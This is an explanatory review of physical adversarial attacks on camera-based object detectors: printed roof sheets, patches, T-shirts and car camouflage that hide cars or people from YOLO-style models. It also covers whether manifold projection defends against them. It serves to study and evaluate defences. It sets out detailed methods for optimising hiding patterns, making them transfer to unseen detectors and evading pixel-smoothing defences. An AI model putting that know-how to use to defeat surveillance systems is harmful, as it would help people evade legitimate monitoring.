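# Physical Adversarial Attacks on Camera-Based Object Detectors, and Whether Projection onto the Data Manifold Defends Against Them

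## What are an object detector, an adversarial patch and the data manifold?

An object detector is a computer model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives each box a class (such as "car") and a confidence between 0 and 1. In a physical adversarial attack, someone puts a real object, usually a printed pattern, in front of the camera to make the detector fail. For example, a printed sheet on a car's roof can stop the detector from drawing a box around the car as it passes under a fixed traffic camera in plain view. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) staged this attack on a side street, and the average confidence of an undefended detector fell from 0.83 to 0.01. With an average that low, at most about 3% of the scores could reach 0.5, the usual cut-off for drawing a box.

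The set-up comes from an earlier experiment by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They fixed printed A0 sheets (1189 by 841 mm) to car roofs and filmed the cars in a car park from a drone. Cars without a sheet scored above 0.9, but two of the same cars scored 0.315 and 0.396 with a sheet.

### From a frame to boxes

Both teams attacked a version of YOLO, a family of detectors introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). The original model resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell outputs two boxes, and each box consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence score. Each cell also outputs a probability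 for each of 20 classes, given that it contains an object. The model therefore outputs 98 boxes per image, regardless of how many objects the image contains.

Training pushes the confidence towards zero in cells without an object. In cells with an object, it pushes the confidence towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so high confidence means both that an object is there and that the box fits it. To score a box for a particular class, the system multiplies the confidence by the class probability. For example, a confidence of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "car" give a score of 0.72. The system then discards boxes that score below a threshold and uses non-maximum suppression to keep only the highest-scoring of several boxes that cover the same object.

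So an attacker can hide a car just by lowering the scores of its boxes below the threshold. The network still produces the boxes, but the detector discards them. The pattern does not have to cover the car, because the network uses features from the entire image for each box. Du and colleagues lowered one car's score from 0.914 to 0.288 with strips of pattern on the ground around it.

Later versions keep the principle. YOLOv3, the version used on the side street, predicts on three grids, from coarse to fine, with three boxes per cell. Its confidence is often called the "objectness score". The current generation has dropped the duplicate-removal step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to give one box per object directly and takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image, depending on the model's size. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, who work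 for the company that develops the model, call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry.

### What counts as a detection

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33. Testers usually require an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a detection as correct.

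A box that passes the confidence threshold and the IoU test is a true positive. A box that passes the threshold but matches no object is a false positive, and an object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that it finds. Raising the confidence threshold tends to improve precision, but it can lower recall and never raises it.

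Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold. As Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the procedure, testers vary the threshold systematically, compute precision and recall at every step, plot one against the other and take the area under the curve. The average of AP over all classes is mean average precision, or mAP, the most common yardstick for detectors according to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021). YOLO26 reaches between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. (COCO scores average over stricter IoU requirements as well, so they look low beside scores that demand only 0.5.)

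AP can be very misleading for a hiding attack, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. If every car scores 0.14 and everything else scores 0.05, AP is perfect, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 detects nothing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector that they had trained further on images of the side street kept an AP of 0.95 under their strongest attack, even though its mean confidence on the cars was 0.14.

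Mean confidence, their main metric, is the average score over all the real objects. It captures damage that AP conceals, but it can't distinguish a detector that finds some objects and misses others from one that barely finds them all. If two cars score 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 has found one car and missed the other. Two cars at 0.51 have almost the same mean, but both get a box. The standard deviation helps separate such cases. Against the printed sheet, the further-trained detector had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary that much around 0.38 only if some are above 0.5, so the sheet hid the car in some frames but not in others.

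Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its goal. If the two cars appear in separate images, the ASR at a threshold of 0.5 is 50 per cent. ASR changes with the threshold, and it can overstate the attack's effect if it includes cars that the detector would have missed anyway. Du and colleagues found both AP and ASR hard to interpret for their purpose and proposed a normalised detection rate for video. This is the share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the sheet on it, divided by the share in which it finds the same car without the sheet. If the detector finds the car in 30 of 100 frames with the sheet and in 90 of 100 without it, the rate is one third.

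Even a count of the frames in which a detector misses its target doesn't directly measure the harm done. Many surveillance systems add a tracker, a program that links boxes from frame to frame into the path of one car or person. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that a miss in a single frame may have little practical effect if the tracker recovers the target afterwards. If a car has to cross the whole field of view unseen, detection in thirty frames out of a hundred may be enough to reveal it.

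### Perturbations and patches

Write x for the image, y for the correct answer and f for the detector. The loss L is a number that grows as the output f(x) departs from y, and training consists of changing the detector to make the loss small. An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the image that makes the loss large. In the standard definition, which Wang and colleagues use, δ solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to δ ∈ Δ,

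where Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker. The set matters as much as the maximum. Without it the problem is trivial, since painting the whole frame black would hide every car in it.

Early research on detectors mostly let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*). The set Δ then contains all changes that move no pixel value by more than a fixed limit, such as 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice the difference. But the attacker needs access to the image file or video stream, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to hide a car from the detector.

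An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image. Outside that region δ must be zero, and inside it the attacker may choose any colours. Someone with a printer can do this without touching the camera. A patch can also move an image further than a faint change to every pixel does, measured by the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values. In a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, shifting every value by 8 steps moves the image by about 23 units, where 1 unit is the difference between black and white in one value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 1.4 per cent of that image, but it moves the image by about 43 units if it changes each value by half the full range. Defences that smooth away faint noise rely on the change being small everywhere, and Zheng and colleagues note that they do less well against patches.

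A printed patch cannot change from frame to frame, so the attacker needs one pattern that works across many images. The attacker finds this pattern by optimising it against a detector before printing it.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, which lowers recall. A creating attack makes it report an object that is not there, which lowers precision; Zheng and colleagues call these "appearing" attacks. In a surveillance system, a missed detection can suppress an alarm, and Dela Cruz and colleagues observe that many false detections can distract the people who watch the screens. The car roof is an example of hiding, and most of the evidence on printed patches also concerns hiding.

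The attacker's knowledge matters more when interpreting a result. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the patch on one model and uses it on another. Wang and colleagues assume that this attacker can download the public detector the defender started from and collect pictures of the same street, but knows nothing about the defence. They consider this the most practical attack. In a defence-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, the attacker has the defended system, including its parameters, and optimises the patch against it. The detector with further training had a mean confidence of 0.36 under a digital version of the transfer patch and 0.14 under the defence-aware patch.

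Few real attackers will have the defender's parameters, but testing against attackers who do shows the worst that can happen. Du and colleagues add that the assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because a detector may come from open-source code or an attacker may reverse-engineer it. A defence tested only against transfer attacks may work only because the patch was made for a different system. Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on existing patch defences and got past them to a substantial degree.

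### The data manifold and projection

One family of defences models what ordinary images have in common rather than modelling the patch. A frame filled with random pixel values will almost certainly look like static, because realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. According to the manifold hypothesis, this part is, at least approximately, a smooth surface of low dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives the example of a set of pictures of a sculpted face. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, so it is a list of 4,096 numbers. But the pictures differ only in the camera's position, which takes two numbers to describe, and the lighting, which takes one. They therefore lie on a curved and folded three-dimensional surface inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

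Nobody knows the full list of factors that determine ordinary photographs, but researchers can estimate how many there are. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points inside it if the data lie on a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. It estimates between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image at the usual size, and between 22 and 37 for COCO. These figures are rough because they depend on how many neighbours are counted, but they are thousands of times smaller than the number of pixel values. *3L-D* (2026), a study of images taken at different light levels,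 found a lower dimension for clean video frames than for standard photo collections, as expected when each frame resembles the one before. Images from a fixed camera over one street should also have a low dimension.

The hypothesis is an approximation, and Pope and colleagues themselves call it controversial. Images may lie on several separate surfaces of different dimension rather than on one. That would better fit the dimension estimates in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), which varied widely between classes of object. Much of machine learning also uses the word "manifold" loosely, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns, without claiming to meet the mathematical definition.

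A projection here maps any point to the nearest point in an allowed set. If the allowed set is the floor, the projection of a lamp is the spot directly beneath it. Projecting that spot again changes nothing, because it is already on the floor. This property, P(P(x)) = P(x), is called idempotence. If the allowed set is the data manifold, the projection of a damaged image is the realistic image closest to it.

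No formula for the data manifold exists, so any such projection has to be learned from examples. In *Idempotent Generative Network*, Shocher, Dravid and colleagues (2023) trained a network to return real images unchanged and to turn any other input into something that a second pass would not change. A network that returned every input unchanged would meet both requirements, so they also trained it to keep the set of images it returns unchanged as small as possible. The trained network could move corrupted images back towards realistic ones.

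An operation can be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, without being a projection onto the data manifold. Painting every image black is one example. Wang and colleagues use "projection" in a different sense. They black out everything outside the labelled boxes in their training images, note that this is idempotent, and treat it as a practical stand-in for projection. Their detector receives the raw frame at test time, whereas a test-time defence based on manifold projection alters the frame before the detector processes it.

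The definition also does not guarantee that the realistic image nearest to an attacked frame is the same street without the sheet. That depends partly on whether the patch takes the image off the manifold or leaves it there as an unusual but realistic picture of a car. The questions are therefore whether moving an attacked frame onto the data manifold restores the missing box, whether it still does so when the attacker has planned for it, and whether background subtraction or further training on images from the site would protect the camera better.

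## How does a printed pattern hide an object from a camera?

An attacker optimises a hiding pattern on a computer by making many small corrections to it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used this method to make a patterned square of cardboard that hides the person holding it.

Their program starts with a square of random colours. It runs the detector on a collection of photographs to find the people, pastes the square onto each of them and runs the detector again. It then calculates how to change each pixel's colour to lower the detector's score, and shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction. The score falls as the program repeats this over many rounds and many photographs. The detector stays the same throughout, unlike in ordinary training, which adjusts the network.

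To calculate the pattern, an attacker needs the parameters of a detector, but not necessarily the one the camera uses, since a transfer attack can use a public model. The attacker doesn't need hand-labelled photographs, because the detector supplies the bounding boxes. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use footage of the target scene, and they expect a pattern made for one scene to work better there than a general one. They did not test this, but it is a realistic concern for a fixed camera, which always films the same scene.

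### The objective

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, wrote the attacker's aim as a single formula. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern P that solves

min E[ s(x ⊕ t(P)) ] + λ TV(P).

Here x is a photograph of the object, and t is a random transformation of the pattern, such as a rotation or a change in brightness. The term x ⊕ t(P) is the photograph with the transformed pattern pasted onto the object. The function s gives the detector's highest confidence in any box of the class that the attacker wants to hide, because a single box above the threshold reveals the object. E is the expected value, or average, over all the photographs and transformations. TV(P) is the total variation, a measure of how rough the pattern is, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the roughness penalty.

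The formula resembles the earlier definition of an adversarial perturbation, except that the goal is a low score instead of a high loss, and all images share one pattern instead of each having its own change δ.

How well a patch hides a person depends heavily on which score it is designed to lower. Thys and colleagues made patches to lower the objectness score, the probability of the class "person", or the product of the two. They used the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers, so AP without a patch was 100 by construction. It fell to 25.5 with the objectness patch and 42.8 with the product patch, but only to 82.1 with the class patch. A square of random noise lowered it to 94.0, so covering part of the person accounts for little of the effect. Lowering the class probability tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. One of the product patches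 looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

### Angle, distance and light

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves slightly. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with expectation over transformation, a method that draws new random angles, distances and lighting conditions at every optimisation step and lowers the average loss over them. The E in the formula denotes this average.

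Suppose a detector's confidence that an object is present is 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9 in three poses with pattern A, and 0.3 in all three with pattern B. The mean is 0.62 for A and 0.3 for B, so an attacker who minimises the mean would choose B. An attacker who optimised for the first pose alone would choose A. If the detector only reports objects with confidence above 0.5, B hides the object in all three poses and A hides it only in the first.

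A pattern with a lower average can still hide the object less often. A third pattern that gives a confidence of 0.55 in every pose has a lower mean than A, but the detector would draw a box every time. Attackers can partly correct for this by optimising more on difficult cases. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, for example, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) sampled a viewing angle more often if the detector was still confident there.

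Athalye and colleagues tested their method on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the class they had picked at random, in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. They made a baseball the same way, and the classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. They also found that an attacker generally has to change an object's appearance more to fool the classifier across a wider range of transformations.

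### Blur and ink

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the form used by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, it is

TV(P) = Σ |p(i, j) − p(i+1, j)| + |p(i, j) − p(i, j+1)|,

where p(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. Take a single row of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 changes three times, so its total variation is 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 contains just as much black and white but changes once, so its total variation is 1.

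The difference matters once the camera is too far away to resolve single pixels. If the camera averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, the first row becomes 0.5, 0.5, which is plain grey, while the second becomes 0, 1, so only the coarse pattern survives. Without the penalty, the optimisation can rely on fine detail that works on the computer but that a real camera doesn't capture.

How much the penalty helps depends on the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimised camouflage for cars in a driving simulator, with the camera 5 to 40 metres away. Without the penalty, the success rate against detectors not used in the optimisation fell from 80–82 per cent to 66–68 per cent. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, found that the penalty made almost no difference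 in digital tests. They built their patches from superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with a single colour. These patches were already coarse, which may explain why the penalty had so little effect.

Ink creates a separate problem, because a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. The non-printability score measures how far a pattern strays from the colours that a printer can produce:

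NPS(P) = Σ min |p − c|,

where the sum runs over the pixels p and the minimum over the printable colours c. A pixel that matches a printable colour adds nothing. If a pixel has the value 1.0 and the nearest printable value is 0.9, it adds 0.1. Thys and colleagues added this score, multiplied by a weight of its own, to the objective.

Xu and colleagues left out the non-printability score because they found its weight hard to choose and because its abrupt changes hinder the optimisation. They estimated how each digital colour looks in print and applied that conversion before pasting the pattern into the photograph, which treats printing as one more transformation, like distance or light. Bagley and colleagues dropped the score when they displayed their patches on a screen. They credit both penalties to a 2016 attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames.

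### From stop signs to clothing

The first targets were flat and rigid. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) extended expectation over transformation from classifiers to object detectors and used it on stop signs. It attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Several regions can cover the same sign, so the pattern has to cause an error in all of them. The attack changed only the red part of the sign and kept the white lettering, so that people could still read it.

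Chen and colleagues printed three signs with strong changes and three with weaker ones, and photographed each indoors from 15 positions. The attack succeeded in 14 photographs each for two of the strongly changed signs and in 11 for the third, and these three also fooled the detector from a moving car. The weaker versions succeeded in only 2, 8 and 8 photographs. From five feet away at an angle of 60 degrees, the detector recognised all six signs. Chen and colleagues had not simulated the distortion at that angle, and expectation over transformation protects an attack only against the changes the attacker included.

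People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in clothing, size and posture, and no fixed spot on the body suits a patch. In 2019, Thys and colleagues handled this variety by optimising the pattern for a cardboard square on photographs of many people. The patch was still sensitive to position. They had always pasted it at the centre of the person during the optimisation, and when it failed to hide someone, it was usually off-centre.

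Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. Xu and colleagues filmed a person in a shirt with a checkerboard print and tracked the corners of the squares across frames. They then used a thin plate spline, a mathematical description of smooth bending, to deform their pattern in the same way while optimising it. In digital tests against YOLOv2, the resulting pattern hid the wearer in 74 per cent of frames, compared with 48 per cent for a pattern optimised without the bending and 24 per cent for the cardboard design. On real shirts, the pattern optimised with bending reached 57 per cent and the cardboard design 18 per cent.

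A patch on the chest also disappears from view when the wearer turns. Covering the whole garment with copies weakens the attack, because the camera often sees pieces of several copies and no complete one. In Hu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the cardboard design lowered YOLOv2's AP to 0.352, but random cut-outs from a tiled version lowered it only to 0.827.

They solved this with a repeating texture in which every piece works by itself. During the optimisation, they cut random windows from a small pattern whose opposite edges join up, and lowered the detector's score for each window. Cut-outs from the finished texture gave an AP of 0.362, about as low as with the complete cardboard patch. They also had the cloth made into garments and filmed three people turning slowly while wearing them. Averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the success rate was 0.89 for a dress, 0.77 for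 a T-shirt and 0.29 for a skirt. The larger garments showed the camera more of the texture. All three garments did worse from the side, where less cloth is visible.

The repeating texture was very conspicuous, and it was hard to disguise because it had to repeat. In 2023, some of the same researchers modelled the clothed body in three dimensions and optimised a camouflage print, which people might wear anyway. Neighbouring points on a shirt can lie far apart on the flat pieces of cloth, so if a program simply stretches the flat design to imitate movement, colours from the back can appear on the sleeves. Hu and colleagues therefore worked out the movement on a second map of the shirt, which keeps neighbouring points on the body next to each other, and kept the flat map for making the garment.

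A texture that covers an entire car has to work from every side. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, found that corrections to the texture from different viewpoints can cancel each other out. For example, the attack may need a darker patch of roof to work from the left and a lighter one to work from the right. A distant car also covers few pixels, so each step corrects only scattered points of the texture. The researchers spread each correction to nearby points and removed the conflicting parts of the corrections, starting with the views in which the attack was weakest. This improved the success rate over earlier methods by an average of 13.46 per cent across distances and 11.03 per cent across angles.

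A sheet on a car roof under a fixed camera avoids most of these problems. It is flat and rigid like a stop sign, and the camera sees it from a limited range of angles.

### Transfer to other detectors

Expectation over transformation averages over what the camera might see, but it doesn't account for a change of detector, and the early patterns worked poorly on detectors they were not made for. Chen and colleagues tested one of their signs on seven other detector designs, and six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs. The T-shirt patterns of Xu and colleagues succeeded in only 10 to 13 per cent of frames when tested on a different detector.

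In 2025, Bagley and colleagues compared the cardboard design with one of their superpixel patches. They optimised both on YOLOv2 and pasted them into photographs of pedestrians. The table gives AP out of 100, and a lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Detector tested | Random pattern | Thys and colleagues' design | Bagley and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2 | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5s (small) | 93.8 | 33.3 | 44.2 |
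| YOLOv5x (large) | 88.4 | 80.7 | 77.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 50.6 |

The superpixel patch is clearly better on YOLOv2 itself, but it loses most of that advantage on the larger and less similar detectors. The random pattern, which serves as a control, accounts for about half of the superpixel patch's effect on the large version of YOLOv5. Bagley and colleagues also tested physical transfer by showing the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, but found the results too weak to report.

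Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, obtained much stronger digital transfer by attacking several stages of the detector together. They optimized the patch to lower the detector's confidence, shift the predicted boxes away from the person and interfere with the removal of duplicate boxes. On the same collection of pedestrian photographs, mean AP fell below 45 out of 100 for every pairing of eight detectors. Their tables include no random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from covering the person. They tested the printed patches only at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, far closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. The part of the attack that targets duplicate removal would also have no obvious target in a detector like YOLO26, which has dropped that step.

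Another approach is to optimise the pattern against several detectors at once. Xu and colleagues had already tried this with two, and found that here too the average can hide a failure. When they minimised the average loss, the digital success rate was 60 per cent on YOLOv2 but 32 per cent on Faster R-CNN. When they gave more weight to whichever detector the pattern was less effective against, the rates were 53 and 47 per cent.

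Liu and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to four dissimilar detectors. To choose them, they compared the corrections that each pair of candidates produced for the same texture, and preferred pairs whose corrections conflicted. Two closely related detectors gave much worse transfer than two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth detector to the four gained almost nothing. Liu and colleagues then combined the conflicting corrections in a way that kept one detector's from cancelling another's. They also added a term to the objective that weakened the detectors' internal responses to the car, reasoning that different networks extract similar features from the same object. Without this term, success on unseen detectors fell by 13 to 15 percentage points.

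With the full method, the camouflage succeeded in about 80 per cent of simulated cases against unseen detectors. The rate was 71 to 73 per cent on a physical 1:18 scale model car. This is much better evidence of physical transfer than the earlier studies offered, although a model car is easier to cover and film than a full-sized car in traffic.

A detector adapted from a public model, like the one in the side-street experiment, may be vulnerable even though patterns transfer poorly between unrelated detectors. An attacker can download the same public model and design a pattern against it, and the pattern then only has to keep working after the extra training.

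### Why defences against noisy pixels miss smooth patterns

Some defences clean the image before detection, for instance by finding or smoothing regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Bagley and colleagues conclude that an attack must be coarse and smooth to survive such cleaning, and patches made for the physical world already tend to be both. The total variation penalty reduces the same differences between neighbouring pixels that these defences measure. An attacker who adds the penalty so that the patch still works when photographed therefore also partly evades the filter, perhaps without knowing it exists.

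The pattern is hard for a defender to filter out. Of the two pixel rows, a filter can easily flag 0, 1, 0, 1 as noise. But 0, 0, 1, 1 is a single edge, like the border of a window or a white line on the road, and a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove much of the street. Blurring the frame is also of limited use, because it affects the pattern much as distance does, and the attacker has already optimised for distance. Colour is not a reliable clue either, since the non-printability score pulls the pattern towards colours that also appear on posters and shop signs.

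Total variation compares each pixel only with its immediate neighbours, so a smooth pattern can have a low value even if the whole pattern looks unlike anything that normally appears on a car or a shirt. A defence that models whole images could in principle detect a patch that a noise filter misses.

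## How well do printed attacks work on real video?

A camera filming at 25 frames per second takes 30 pictures of a passing car in 1.2 seconds, and the detector has a new chance to find the car in each one. The pictures also differ, because the car appears larger as it approaches, the viewing angle of the roof changes, the light changes from sun to shade, and movement can blur the pattern.

Suppose a patch hides a car in 90 per cent of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in every frame of a 30-frame clip would be 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4 per cent. To raise that chance to 50 per cent, the patch would have to work in 97.7 per cent of frames.

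But neighbouring frames aren't independent. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 6 cm between frames, so the pose, light and background hardly change, and a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. If the patch works or fails in blocks of ten frames, the chance of hiding a car in all 30 is 0.9 cubed, or 73 per cent. If it works or fails for a whole pass, the chance is 90 per cent. If every car passes through an angle at which the patch fails for three of the 30 frames, the chance is zero, even though the patch still hides cars in 90 per cent of frames.

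With a tracker, it also matters whether the misses are consecutive. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang et al., 2025) describes a typical tracker, which predicts where each known object will appear in the next frame and uses the IoU between predictions and new boxes to match boxes to objects. These predictions can bridge a few missed frames, but after a longer gap the tracker may drop the car and give it a new identity when it reappears. Ten misses in a row may therefore break a track that might survive ten misses scattered over 30 frames.

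### Cars filmed from above

Du and colleagues filmed their patterns from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m above a side street, and from a drone 60 m above a car park. Wang and colleagues later used the side-street scene to test their defence. The videos contain 5,783 frames with patterns and 1,568 without. Conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had the detector's parameters and optimised each pattern on photographs of the scene where they would use it.

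For each car, they divided the mean score with the pattern by the mean score without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the pattern lowered the mean score by three quarters.

| Scene and car | Roof sheet, moving | Roof sheet, parked in sun | Roof sheet, parked in shade | Strips on the ground, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, grey | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.429 |
| Side street, white | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.748 |
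| Car park, grey | – | 0.509 | – | – |
| Car park, white | – | 0.746 | – | – |
| Car park, blue | – | – | 0.208 | – |

The roof sheet worked well on the side street, even on moving cars, but the car park results vary much more. Cars there typically scored about 0.9 without a sheet. If the white car did too, its ratio of 0.746 means it averaged nearly 0.7 with the sheet, and the detector probably still found it much of the time.

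Both the grey and the white car were easier to hide from a height of 40 m than from 60 m, which suggests that distance weakens the attack. However, Du and colleagues did not vary height alone, as the two scenes also differed in camera, background and printed pattern.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of weather only digitally, by adding artificial rain, snow, fog and autumn colours to photographs. The side-street roof sheet reduced the detector's scores by an average of 71 per cent in the original photographs and 62 per cent in the altered ones. A sheet of random colours reduced them by about 30 per cent in both. Oddly, including weather in the optimisation made the pattern less effective even in the altered photographs, where it reduced scores by 56 per cent. They did not explain why.

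The strips on the ground worked better than the roof sheet in the digital test but worse on the real street. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital test and similarly found that the strips reduced scores by 86 per cent and the roof sheet by 73 per cent. They used Du and colleagues' measurements for the physical test, so their study doesn't independently confirm that the best placement changes in the real world.

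Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which a computer can set exactly but a person laying paper on a road cannot. A roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view. Their explanation is plausible, but the physical evidence for the strips comes from two parked cars.

The choice of metric may also explain part of the reversal. In the same digital test, the roof sheet lowered mean AP from 56.2 to 6.0 out of 100 and the strips lowered it to 7.5, so the roof sheet was already slightly better by that measure. A random sheet on the roof lowered mean AP to 20.0, so simply covering the roof accounts for much of the drop.

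### The desert test

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a very different result. They had a drone film a Jeep as it drove around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). They fixed printed patterns 4 feet (1.2 m) square to its roof and laid others on the ground along its route. Across 22 videos and four versions of Faster R-CNN, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended, and they called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective".

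The patterns did work on the computer. Of two patterns made for one detector, the smaller lowered its mean AP from 0.45 to 0.19 (random colours lowered it to 0.40), and the larger lowered it to zero. A pattern also worked when the researchers pasted it digitally into a desert image. When they photographed printed patterns close up with a phone, the detector reported many objects that weren't there. The patterns therefore failed somewhere between the printed sheet and the drone's picture of it.

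Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main cause was scale. They had optimised some patterns on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. At that scale, a pattern of 160 by 160 pixels would be 48 m wide, but they printed it 1.2 m wide, one-fortieth of that width. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect completely.

The team used expectation over transformation, which is meant to prevent this kind of failure, for only one pattern. They varied that pattern's size between half and double during optimisation and saw no improvement, but that range is too narrow to help much against a fortyfold change.

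The attack also had a different aim from that of Du and colleagues, who lowered the highest score in the image to hide the car directly. The desert patterns were designed to increase the detector's whole training loss, which mainly produced false boxes inside the pattern and sometimes suppressed real objects nearby. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a pattern on the vehicle to be hidden makes little practical sense, because the false boxes would reveal its position. They put it there so they could film the pattern against many backgrounds. The test is therefore weak evidence about hiding attacks, although it is striking that the patterns produced no false boxes in it either.

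Patch size doesn't explain the disagreement, since the desert sheets covered about 1.5 square metres and Du and colleagues' roof sheets about 1.0. Detector type probably isn't the main reason either. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) pasted patterns onto aircraft in aerial photographs and tested ten detectors, with AP on the clean images set to 100. Patterns made for the detector under test lowered AP to 6 for YOLOv2, 33 for Faster R-CNN and 74 for Swin Transformer. Random noise lowered Faster R-CNN's AP only to 81, so Faster R-CNN is clearly vulnerable to an optimised pattern.

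Their results also show why small studies can disagree about design choices, since the better placement and resolution depended on the detector. Placing the pattern beside the aircraft instead of on it made the attack much stronger against the smallest version of YOLOv5 (an AP of 39 instead of 84) but weaker against YOLOv2 (21 instead of 6). A pattern with three times as many pixels per side worked better against Faster R-CNN and worse against YOLOv2.

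Hartnett and colleagues most likely got the desert result because they did not match their patterns to the scene. Du and colleagues used photographs of the same street and resized the pattern to its true size in them, whereas the desert team used public image collections and filmed from two to three times the height. Neither team changed these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a judgement. If it is right, the desert test is weak evidence about attacks on a fixed camera, because an attacker who knows where the camera is can work out how large the car will appear.

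### Pedestrians under a surveillance camera

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed patterned clothing for cameras that look down on people, and optimised it for unbroken runs of misses. They rendered a moving figure in sequences of eight frames and minimised

L = 1 − Σ w(t) S(t) / Σ w(t).

S(t) is close to 1 if the pattern hides the person in frame t and close to 0 if it doesn't. The weight w(t) grows with the number of consecutive frames just before t in which the person was hidden.

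In a four-frame example, each frame's weight is 1 plus the number of consecutive missed frames just before it. If the detector finds the person only in the first frame, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is 1/7, or about 0.14. If it finds the person only in the last frame, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the loss is 4/10, or 0.4. An ordinary average would give 0.25 in both cases. The loss therefore penalises a detection most when it interrupts a long run of misses.

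The team printed the clothing and filmed it with a commercial surveillance camera, mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m outdoors. A small version of YOLOv5 missed the person in 392 of 525 images, about 75 per cent. Its mean confidence fell from 0.84 with ordinary clothes to 0.39 with the printed ones.

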